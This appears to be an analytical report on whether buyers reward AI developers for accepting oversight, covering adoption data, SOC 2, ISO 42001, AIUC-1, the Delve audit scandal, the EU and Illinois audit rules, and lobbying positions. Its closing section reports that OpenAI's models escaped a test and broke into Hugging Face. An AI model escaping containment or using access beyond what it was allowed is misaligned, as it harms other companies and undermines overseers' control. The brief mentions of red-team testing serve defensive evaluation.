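Anthropic has built much of its public image around safety and has gained business customers very quickly, which is consistent with buyers rewarding caution but doesn't prove that they do. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, counts how many of its business customers pay each AI company. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that 34.4% of these businesses paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), reports that the figures had reached 44.8% and 40.6% by October.

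The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that these figures show which companies pay a supplier, but not how much, and that they lean heavily towards American companies. They also lean towards technology firms and leave out many large enterprises. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an earlier survey of enterprises by the venture capital firm a16z, found that OpenAI took about 56% of spending, while 44% of enterprises used Anthropic's models in production. The firm is an investor in OpenAI.

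Anthropic overtook OpenAI five months before its September promise of access to embedded evaluators, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, so neither can have caused its rise. A more general reputation for caution might have. The promise didn't produce an obvious jump either. Anthropic's share was already almost 44% in July, and its revenue from Ramp's customers grew by only 0.5% in October, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI. But October is too soon to judge the promise's effect, since a large company can take months to choose a supplier.

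SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, made the biggest gain in October, when its share rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Its safety practices have drawn much criticism.

In March 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Anthropic's share rose that month from 24.4% to 30.6%, a record gain. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off". They may have ignored the government's opinion or admired Anthropic for standing its ground. A judge had also temporarily blocked the designation, and Anthropic was already growing fast. The episode shows that a supplier can keep its private customers despite official disapproval, but it doesn't show whether a good audit would attract new ones.

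Coding is the best-supported rival explanation. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to its ability to handle multi-step tasks. Customers also seem to respond when a competitor improves. In August, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reported that OpenAI was growing faster among Ramp's customers, and that Kharazian thought developers were increasingly choosing its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

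Coding startups don't account for all of Anthropic's growth, since a16z found a striking rise even after excluding them, but other companies write software too. In March, Anthropic led OpenAI in software, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector, presumably including healthcare. Banks and law firms have good reasons to want a careful supplier, but so do hospitals, which were apparently slower to choose Anthropic.

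Buyers may accept Anthropic's high prices because its models are good value, which is a simpler explanation than a premium for safety. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, Rolfes (2026) calculated that Claude Opus 4.8, which was near the top of the price list, finished a typical business task to a fixed standard for about $2.56, and judged it the best model for the money. Ramp had written in May that OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply. Rolfes and Ramp disagree about which company was cheaper, but neither account relies on a safety premium to explain what buyers did.

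Cloud distribution probably helped Anthropic as well. It sold its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, while for years OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft's. A company that already buys from Amazon can often add a model to its existing contract and skip much of the supplier review. Ramp's figures probably miss many such purchases, because the payment goes to Amazon.

Kharazian has suggested that brand matters. In March, *Anthropic's Rise*, a blog post that relays his interview with Axios, reported that he considered OpenAI's coding product cheaper than Anthropic's and "arguably better" on some benchmarks. He compared the choice between them to the status difference between blue and green message bubbles on an iPhone. Safety could be part of the brand's appeal, but fashion among programmers could be too.

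Oversight can also make a product less attractive. Сизов reported that Kharazian blamed the disappointing uptake of Claude Fable 5 on its price and on data-retention requirements set by regulators. Anthropic had told Fable users that it had to keep their data for 30 days, which annoyed some of them. Keeping data can help a developer catch misuse, but a law firm would usually prefer its supplier to delete confidential text immediately. Сизов thought Kharazian's explanation might be too simple, because Fable is an expensive model for a narrower range of tasks.

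Better data could separate these explanations:

- Records of won and lost sales would show which suppliers each buyer considered, what evidence it requested and why it rejected the others.
- Spending by task would show whether Anthropic does better where mistakes and leaks are most costly. If a hospital uses Claude for patient records but a cheaper model for advertising copy, trust is a more likely reason than overall quality.
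- Customers' behaviour after a rival releases a better model would help, because those who value a supplier's caution should be slower to leave.
- Researchers could compare Amazon's cloud customers with Microsoft's to estimate how much convenience matters.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment that asked purchasing managers to choose between invented suppliers while randomly varying the price, the coding score and whether an independent auditor had checked the company. If managers were as likely to choose an audited service at $110,000 as an otherwise identical unaudited one at $100,000, the audit would be worth $10,000 to them.

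### What buyers tell surveys

Safety looks more important in surveys than in payment data. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked organizations in 2024 why they switched AI models. In the figures quoted by Willison (2024), 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. The percentages are so close that their order means little, and "security and safety" could cover anything from stolen passwords to catastrophic risks. Menlo said part of Anthropic's growth that year came from some companies switching when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the most capable model.

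The following summer, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed about 150 technical leaders and called coding AI's "first breakout use case". TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) reported the resulting market shares as 32% for Anthropic and 25% for OpenAI, and noted that Menlo had invested heavily in Anthropic. That investment gave Menlo a financial interest in the result. The answers may still be accurate, but a seven-point gap in such a small sample could well be chance.

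Futurum Group, a research firm that advises technology companies, surveyed 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026. Its article *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that 55% named reliability and false answers as a leading challenge, and 53% named privacy and security. When asked how they measure success, 55% chose productivity and 51% chose lower costs. A language model wrote the article and no editor reviewed it, so the figures deserve extra caution.

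People can worry about privacy and still buy the product that saves them the most time. The paper *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for AI certification but concedes that price, convenience, speed or brand still drives many decisions. It concludes that certificates need support from purchasing rules and regulation.

Anthropic evidently thinks its reputation matters to its business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's filing for a share sale lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors. But companies put almost anything that might hurt them in such lists, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that customers pay for safety.

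### An entry ticket or a reason to pay more?

Buyers may require outside oversight of every AI supplier, or they may prefer a supplier that accepts it or pay that supplier more. If every supplier needs it, oversight can work like a driving licence for a delivery job. Applicants need a licence to be considered, but employers don't pay extra for one when every applicant has it.

The evidence that accepting oversight gets suppliers into a market is much stronger. FedRAMP, Cyber Essentials and the EU's rules for banks all make certain checks or contract terms a condition of doing business. If a supplier could win $50 million of federal work but lacks FedRAMP authorization, getting it may be worth almost the whole profit on that work. Once competitors are authorized too, they can compete away much of that profit.

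There is only modest evidence that oversight makes buyers prefer a supplier. Erlei and colleagues showed that people use information about quality to choose between AI systems. But the quality scores in their study measured accuracy, which matters directly to the user, and came from the experimenters, whom participants had no reason to doubt. The evidence that companies will pay more for an audited AI model is even weaker, because coding ability, value for money and distribution could plausibly explain the payment data.

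The credentials that buyers now require from AI suppliers mostly concern security and data. Buyers could also start requiring a frontier safety audit if, for example, bank supervisors told banks to obtain one from their AI suppliers, or a government purchasing office added it to its conditions. Large developers would then have a strong reason to pass the audit, because they would need it to keep existing customers, but little reason to expect higher prices.

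## What do AI certificates and safety audits prove?

Business buyers most often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. The report may contain nothing about AI. Other checks deal more directly with how a model behaves or whether its developer follows its safety policy, but each covers only part of what a customer might want to know.

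| Check | What the checker examines | Standard | Who checks, and who pays | What a customer sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Security controls that the supplier chooses and describes | Broad criteria from the American accountants' institute | An accounting firm, which the supplier pays | The full report, usually under a confidentiality agreement | The report lists the faults, and buyers may go elsewhere |
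| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI work | An international standard | A certification body, which the company pays | A short certificate | The company fixes serious faults or loses the certificate |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent's behaviour in tests, and the controls around it | A private standard with linked insurance | Auditors and testers, whom the supplier pays | A certificate | No certificate, and probably worse insurance terms |
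| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system, before sale | The EU AI Act | Usually the supplier itself | A CE mark and a signed declaration | The supplier may not sell the system |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | How the developer documents its models and handles severe risks | The AI Act, with a code of practice as one way to comply | The EU's AI Office at public expense, plus evaluators the developer brings in | Technical documentation and sometimes a summary | Large fines, or limits on the model |
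| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Whether a large developer keeps to its own safety framework | That framework and the state's publication rules | An outside auditor, whom the developer pays | A summary and a redacted report | Small fines if the state sues |

### What a SOC 2 report leaves to the supplier

A SOC 2 report starts with the supplier's description of its system and a list of the controls it says it has. An accountant then tests those controls. A Type I report covers whether they were well designed on a particular day, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Every report must cover security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing.

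The accountants' institute wrote the current criteria in 2017 and revised its guidance on them in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The criteria contain no common baseline for AI. One AI company might ask its accountant to check that it never trains models on customers' data, while another leaves this out, and both can receive a clean report. No criterion specifically requires anyone to test whether hidden instructions in an email can make an AI assistant leak files.

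The report may also leave out the AI model. If a hospital buys note-writing software from a startup that uses OpenAI's model, the startup's report can exclude OpenAI's controls as long as it discloses this. The hospital then needs OpenAI's report too. A careful reader can find these gaps, but a scandal in 2026 suggested that many buyers don't read the reports.

### The Delve affair

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, promised that its software would get companies through SOC 2 audits in days instead of months. It took part in Y Combinator, a prestigious programme for startups. MIT's student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported that Delve was soon worth $300 million. Delve prepared much of the audit paperwork, and separate audit firms signed the reports.

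In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email warning that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their audit reports and alleging that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the claims were false and their reports were still valid. He confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports.

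According to Inc., a former client using a pseudonym published a much longer accusation on 18 March 2026. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and relied on audit firms that signed whatever they received.

DeepDelver found that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about software that scans devices automatically. People often summarize this as 493 nearly identical reports, but the count covers only that one sentence. Companies that start from the same template will share sentences even if their audits are honest.

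The auditors' conclusions are stronger evidence. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found that in all of them the auditors gave the same reasons for leaving certain controls untested, namely that the client had not suffered a security incident, made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer during the audit period. All 259 also had the same word missing from the same sentence. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict and test results before the client had described its system.

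If the final reports matched these drafts, somebody wrote the results before anyone did the tests. But the leaked files alone can't show what auditors did afterwards. Delve said in its defence that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance (2026).

By 4 April, Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways. Villpress reported that Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, cited trust as the reason without confirming any specific allegation, and that no independent public investigation had fully verified the claims. According to TechCrunch reporting summarized by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering clients free new audits, and it described its templates as only starting points. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast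 and fell short" of its standards. He had retreated considerably from his December assurances, but he did not admit fraud.

According to DeepDelver, quite a few large companies never opened the reports and just ticked a box. Others asked for the evidence behind them, such as a recent risk assessment or the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. DeepDelver's company could not answer honestly and lost several deals. This account comes from one anonymous client, which admits it kept quiet about false answers it had given to buyers.

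Buyers could have checked the audit firm's licence and asked the firm what it had tested. The repeated wording would have been harder to notice, because a buyer usually sees only one supplier's report, under a confidentiality agreement. Comparing hundreds of reports became possible only after a leak.

Delve's low price was a warning sign for its clients, as it was with the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat. DeepDelver's company negotiated the fee down from $15,000 to $6,000, which was supposed to cover SOC 2, another security certificate and 200 hours of penetration testing. Even at $50 an hour, the testing alone would have cost $10,000. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan.

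### A certificate for the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of the ISO 9001 quality standard. To be certified, a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct the problems it finds. The standard lists 38 controls, but a company can leave some out if it explains why. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

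The certificate covers the management system and does not guarantee how any model behaves. Suppose a company finds that its software gets one medicine dose in 200 wrong. The company records the risk, decides that doctors will catch the errors, and schedules a review. An auditor might conclude that it followed a proper process, even though a hospital might find the error rate unacceptable.

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their AI products. Amazon's first certificate covered four named services, including the one that sells other companies' models. Buyers therefore have to check that a certificate covers the product they want.

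A buyer can tell from an ISO certificate that an auditor has asked the company to show how it makes decisions about AI, but may not be able to tell this from a SOC 2 report. The buyer normally sees only the certificate, not the auditor's detailed findings, so a company that barely passed looks the same as one that did very well.

### When the certificate comes with insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, created the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the supplier's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or do something harmful. They repeat the tests at least every three months because agents and attacks change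 quickly. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents based on AIUC-1 certification.

Insurance could give a certifier a reason to be strict. If an insurer covers 100 certified suppliers, and each has a 2% chance a year of a $5 million claim, it expects to pay $10 million a year. That doubles to $20 million if sloppy testing lets in suppliers that are twice as risky. TRUSTe, by contrast, paid nothing when a website with its privacy seal sent people spam.

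The incentive depends on who pays the claims, so buyers should ask who that is. A company that designs the tests, sells the certificates and arranges policies on behalf of other insurers may lose little when a claim comes in, at least until those insurers stop working with it.

Insurance also weakens the supplier's incentive to be careful. If a leak costs $1 million and the policy pays all but $50,000, the supplier loses only $50,000 at first, though the leak may also damage its reputation and raise its future premiums. An insured supplier can afford to compensate the customer if the policy covers that kind of harm and the supplier is liable for it. No ordinary policy would be large enough to cover the catastrophes that frontier safety laws address.

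### What Europe checks

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the supplier has to show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The supplier then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in Europe.

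For most of these uses, the supplier carries out the whole assessment itself. The main exceptions are certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside certifier, such as many medical devices. A notified body assesses these, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's breast implants. Usually, nobody independent has inspected hiring software that carries a CE mark.

General-purpose models do not go through this process. Their developers must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Only developers of the most powerful models must also manage severe risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

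In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives developers one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models, and a developer that signs it agrees to:

- assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control
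- decide in advance how much risk it will accept
- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available
- give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks
- report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act also apply to developers that don't sign. The AI Office can request information, test a model and require changes. The Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. With a 30% chance of discovery, a fine of that size would deter violations that save the developer up to about $600 million. At the same chance of discovery, the fine for a first violation in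 Illinois would deter those that save up to $300,000.

Customers see much less than the AI Office does. The code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to deal with the risks. A customer such as a European bank therefore has to trust that the AI Office read the full report and acted on it.

The dates have changed, because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards for high-risk systems and EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone those duties. The timetable is now:

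- 2 August 2025: the duties for new general-purpose models began.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on sale before August 2025 have to comply.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending begin.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

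The Illinois law applies its audit duty to a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. From 1 January 2028, the developer must publish and follow a safety framework. It has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it secures model weights and how it manages risks from models that it uses internally.
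2. From the same date, or 90 days after it first meets the threshold, the developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
3. The developer must give the auditor all the material that the job reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may insist that the auditor read this on its premises, and restrict note-taking.
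4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and explains the methods used.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and the report itself. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but has to describe what it removed and why.
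6. The attorney general can sue for fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Violations include not hiring an auditor and breaking the framework.

Having to publish the report itself makes it harder for a developer to hide a serious finding in a vague summary, but the developer chooses what to redact. The Illinois law doesn't give auditors the right to tell the public whether they find a redaction justified, as METR may under its October terms at Anthropic. Even the state is entitled only to a redacted copy, although another clause allows for the possibility that officials sometimes hold the full report.

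A bad audit doesn't bring a fine by itself, but it would hand the attorney general much of the evidence for a lawsuit.

The audit also covers only part of the law. The auditor has to check the section on frameworks, public reports and statements about risk. Other sections require developers to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, so a developer that failed to report an incident could still pass its audit, unless it had promised to report it in its own framework.

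Customers may have to wait some time for the first results, because the law requires developers to start hiring auditors in 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit beforehand. This would help developers fix problems early and learn which of their promises are hardest to keep.

### Why a vague framework is easy to pass

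Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for three months before release, then releases a model after eleven weeks. The auditor reports a deviation. Another developer promises "appropriate testing" and spends two days on it. The auditor may well find that this developer complied. A customer who reads only the audit results would trust the second developer more, even though it spent far less time on testing.

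The law puts some limits on how vague a framework can be. The framework has to cover all ten topics, and an auditor who examines internal controls might criticize a company that cannot show how it decides what is appropriate. But the law sets no minimum amount of testing or maximum level of risk, and the auditor recommends ways to comply better, not ways to make the framework stricter.

A developer can also weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally would probably have complied, because Anthropic announced and explained the change. The audit is much better suited to catching a company that publishes a promise and secretly ignores it.

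An audit might also catch misleading statements. The section under audit forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor could have asked whether Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was misleading, given its privately recorded doubts. Anthropic could fairly have replied that the statement wasn't clearly false, but customers would have learned about the question.

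### Are there enough auditors, and do they know what to do?

The trade groups' objection that nobody has settled who may audit an AI company, or how, also came up in California. A 2025 State Assembly committee analysis recorded the Business Software Alliance's concern that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive. The alliance later argued that companies could use impact assessments and risk management programmes to develop AI responsibly without the problems of third-party audits.

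Those alternatives have a weakness for customers, since a company can do both without letting anyone else check the results. The worry about audit methods is more serious. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the risks, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

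The auditor's job is easier than proving that a model is safe. If a company's framework includes a promise to test whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, the auditor has to establish whether the company ran the test, recorded the result and acted as promised. Ordinary auditors do this kind of work routinely. They need specialist help mainly to judge whether the test was serious.

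The shortage of people may also be smaller than it sounds. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. If ten developers each needed that much work, about six people could do it in a year. A full audit covers many more topics, but even if each took ten times the work, auditing all ten developers in a year would need only about 60 people. Recruiting them is the harder problem, because AI companies want to hire the same people and usually pay more.

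The rule on financial interests may narrow the choice further. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so lawyers will have to decide, for example, whether Anthropic's partnership with Accenture counts as one.

The history of financial auditing partly supports both sides. In the 1930s Congress began to require independent audits of companies that sold shares to the public, when the accounting profession had few binding rules for conducting them. In 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million of goods and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not physically inspected the goods. The next year the profession made such checks standard practice. The legal requirement helped create good auditing methods, but investors relied on bad ones in the meantime. Customers can probably expect something similar from the first Illinois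 audits.

### New York and California stopped short

The compulsory audit is one of the main things Illinois added to the template it shares with California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York legislators dropped an audit requirement during negotiations. The law firm Steptoe noted that earlier California proposals included third-party audits, but SB 53 did not.

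New York will instead have an office for frontier AI within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office could be a stronger check than a private auditor, because a developer cannot choose its regulator, but only if it has enough technical staff to verify the claims in the documents that developers send it.

California has no registered inspectors of frontier AI developers yet, and its new laws don't require any developer to let one in. Some reports in September 2026 gave the opposite impression. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggested that audits were compulsory, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) referred to "new audit requirements".

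SB 813, one of two bills the governor signed on 9 September, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers do not have to hire one or undergo an audit. The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework". Legislators had made clear that it was voluntary in amendments on 24 August, which also removed a planned state commission on AI standards.

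California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules.

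If the registry had covered ordinary SOC 2 reports, it would have made it easier to deal with the kind of audit firm that DeepDelver described. The bill's rules on auditor independence also became weaker as it advanced. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore write it a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

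A California developer might choose a voluntary audit for legal reasons. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. A voluntary system mostly attracts companies that expect to pass, so customers would learn something when a developer takes part, but they would learn less when one declines, because a careful company might just want to avoid the cost.

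### Which questions can a customer answer?

A buyer can get useful answers from these documents by starting with its own question and looking for the check that covers it.

| The customer's question | Where to look | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get at my data? | A Type II SOC 2 report | Systems and suppliers outside the report |
| Will the company train models on my data? | The contract, then SOC 2 or AIUC-1 if the audit covered this | Whether companies further down the supply chain do so |
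| Does the company manage AI risks in an orderly way? | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How well its models behave |
| Can an attacker trick this agent? | AIUC-1 test results | New attacks, and changes since the last test |
| Does this hiring software meet EU rules? | The declaration of conformity | Whether anyone independent agrees |
| Does the developer follow its safety framework? | The Illinois audit, from 2028 | Whether the framework is strict enough |
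| Has a regulator examined the model's severe risks? | The EU rules for general-purpose models | What the regulator found, unless it or the developer publishes this |
| Will the service stay available? | A SOC 2 report that covers availability | Government orders, price rises and the supplier's decision to retire a model |

A hospital could read all of these documents without learning how often the software writes a wrong dose in a patient's notes. It can find out by having doctors compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the appointments. If they find no serious errors in 300 notes, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all notes contain one. It would need a larger sample to check for rarer errors, and a new sample whenever the supplier changes the model.

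## What do AI companies' positions on legislation reveal?

An AI company might support regulation to gain credibility, to get predictable rules, to hold back competitors or to prevent harm. Each motive would lead it to prefer somewhat different laws:

| Motive | Would back | Would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Duties that bind the company itself and that outsiders can verify, such as audits with published results | Protection from lawsuits, and auditors who depend on the company |
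| Predictability | One set of rules for the whole country, and pre-emption (a federal law that displaces state laws) | Different rules in each state, and case-by-case decisions by officials |
| A moat | Licences and fixed costs that small rivals also have to bear | Exemptions for small companies |
| Concern about harm | Rules that reduce risk even if they cost the company sales | Pre-emption that replaces strict rules with weak ones |

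Most of these motives could lead a company to support an annual audit. Its positions on exemptions for small companies and limits on liability are more informative, because the motives conflict on those measures.

The leading developers' public positions on exemptions don't look much like attempts to shut out smaller competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, which requires audits only above a $500 million threshold. In 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark objected that an early version of New York's bill could bring smaller companies large fines for minor breaches. But legislators were never likely to impose yearly audits on startups, so the companies gave up little by not asking for them.

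### Who backed what

The table below lists the positions that companies took in their own names or, where noted, through a trade group. A dash means the company took no prominent position. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write safety plans, hire auditors every year and be able to shut a model down.

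| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Nvidia | Cohere and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful AI (2023) | Asked for compulsory tests and audits | For | Against a single AI regulator | For | Chief AI scientist against | — | — |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sought changes, then mildly favourable | Against | Against unless amended | — | Raised concerns | — | — |
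| California SB 53 (2025) | For | Against, then for by 2026 | Trade groups against | — | Mildly favourable once it had passed | — | — |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Criticized a draft, welcomed the law | Welcomed the law | Trade groups against | Trade group against | Trade groups against | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | For | For | Trade group against | — | Trade group against | — | — |
| Federal pre-emption | Against a ban on state AI laws in 2025, proposed narrower pre-emption in 2026 | For | For | Reportedly lobbied for it | For | For | — |
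| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Not among the first signers | Both signed |

Trade groups make it harder to determine individual companies' positions. The CCIA, which asked the Illinois governor for a veto, represents Google, Meta, Amazon and others, and a member may disagree with any particular letter. Membership also lets a company avoid criticizing a bill publicly while the trade group opposes it.

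### OpenAI, from licences to "reverse federalism"

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He added that the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, called for licences for highly capable models the same month.

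People often treat this as the clearest case of a leading company asking for protection from competitors, since a newcomer would have needed permission to build frontier models. It would also have been an unusually strong commitment, because a developer that broke its promises could have lost the right to build its main product, a far harsher penalty than the fines in Illinois.

Two years later, when rivals were much closer, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. A company that wanted licences to keep rivals out should have wanted them more by then. Such a company might still have changed its mind because it feared Chinese developers, whom an American licence would not slow down, or because the new administration disliked regulation.

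From the start, OpenAI lobbied privately for weaker regulation than it supported in public. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act and had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman was calling for global regulation during the same months.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws, arguing that they risked "bogging down innovation" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, 2025). Five months later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor recommending that the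 state avoid duplicating the EU's code of practice and federal testing.

By 2026 OpenAI was supporting state laws, which Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes as a backup plan. Congress was deadlocked, so the company lobbied state by state for safety laws "that the industry can live with". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political work, calls the plan reverse federalism.

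In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that every state should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond these elements and wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

A company that wanted predictability would favor something very close to a common set of state rules that Congress could later adopt. It would not need those rules to include audits, because three matching laws without audits would have been just as predictable and cheaper to obey. In an opinion article in the Daily Herald, OpenAI praised Illinois for requiring annual audits when most states do not. OpenAI had opposed a bill with annual audits in 2024, so its position on audits changed.

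SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Under the Illinois bill, an auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. This difference may explain OpenAI's change in position, since it could accept the Illinois audit without accepting an outside standard for how careful it must be.

OpenAI's position on liability supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, it backed Illinois SB 3444. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability when its AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused over $1 billion in property damage. The developer would lose this protection if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means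 of enforcing this requirement.

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill. According to PPC Land, she warned that inconsistent state rules could create "friction without meaningfully improving safety". Her argument supports uniform rules, but a uniform rule could just as well make developers liable. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and instead supported the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which included audits of large developers and would have made developers liable for some harms to children.

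There is a reasonable case for capping liability for catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability beyond that adds little deterrence, and Nolan quoted Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The US government capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, but it required operators to buy insurance and, later, to pay into a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 would have given AI developers the protection without requiring anything comparable. I find it very hard to reconcile support for that bill with a strong wish to make safety promises believable.

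### Asking for stricter rules after an accident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

*OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* (Willing, 2026) quotes the proposed changes. They would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen their own defences so that models could not evade internal controls.

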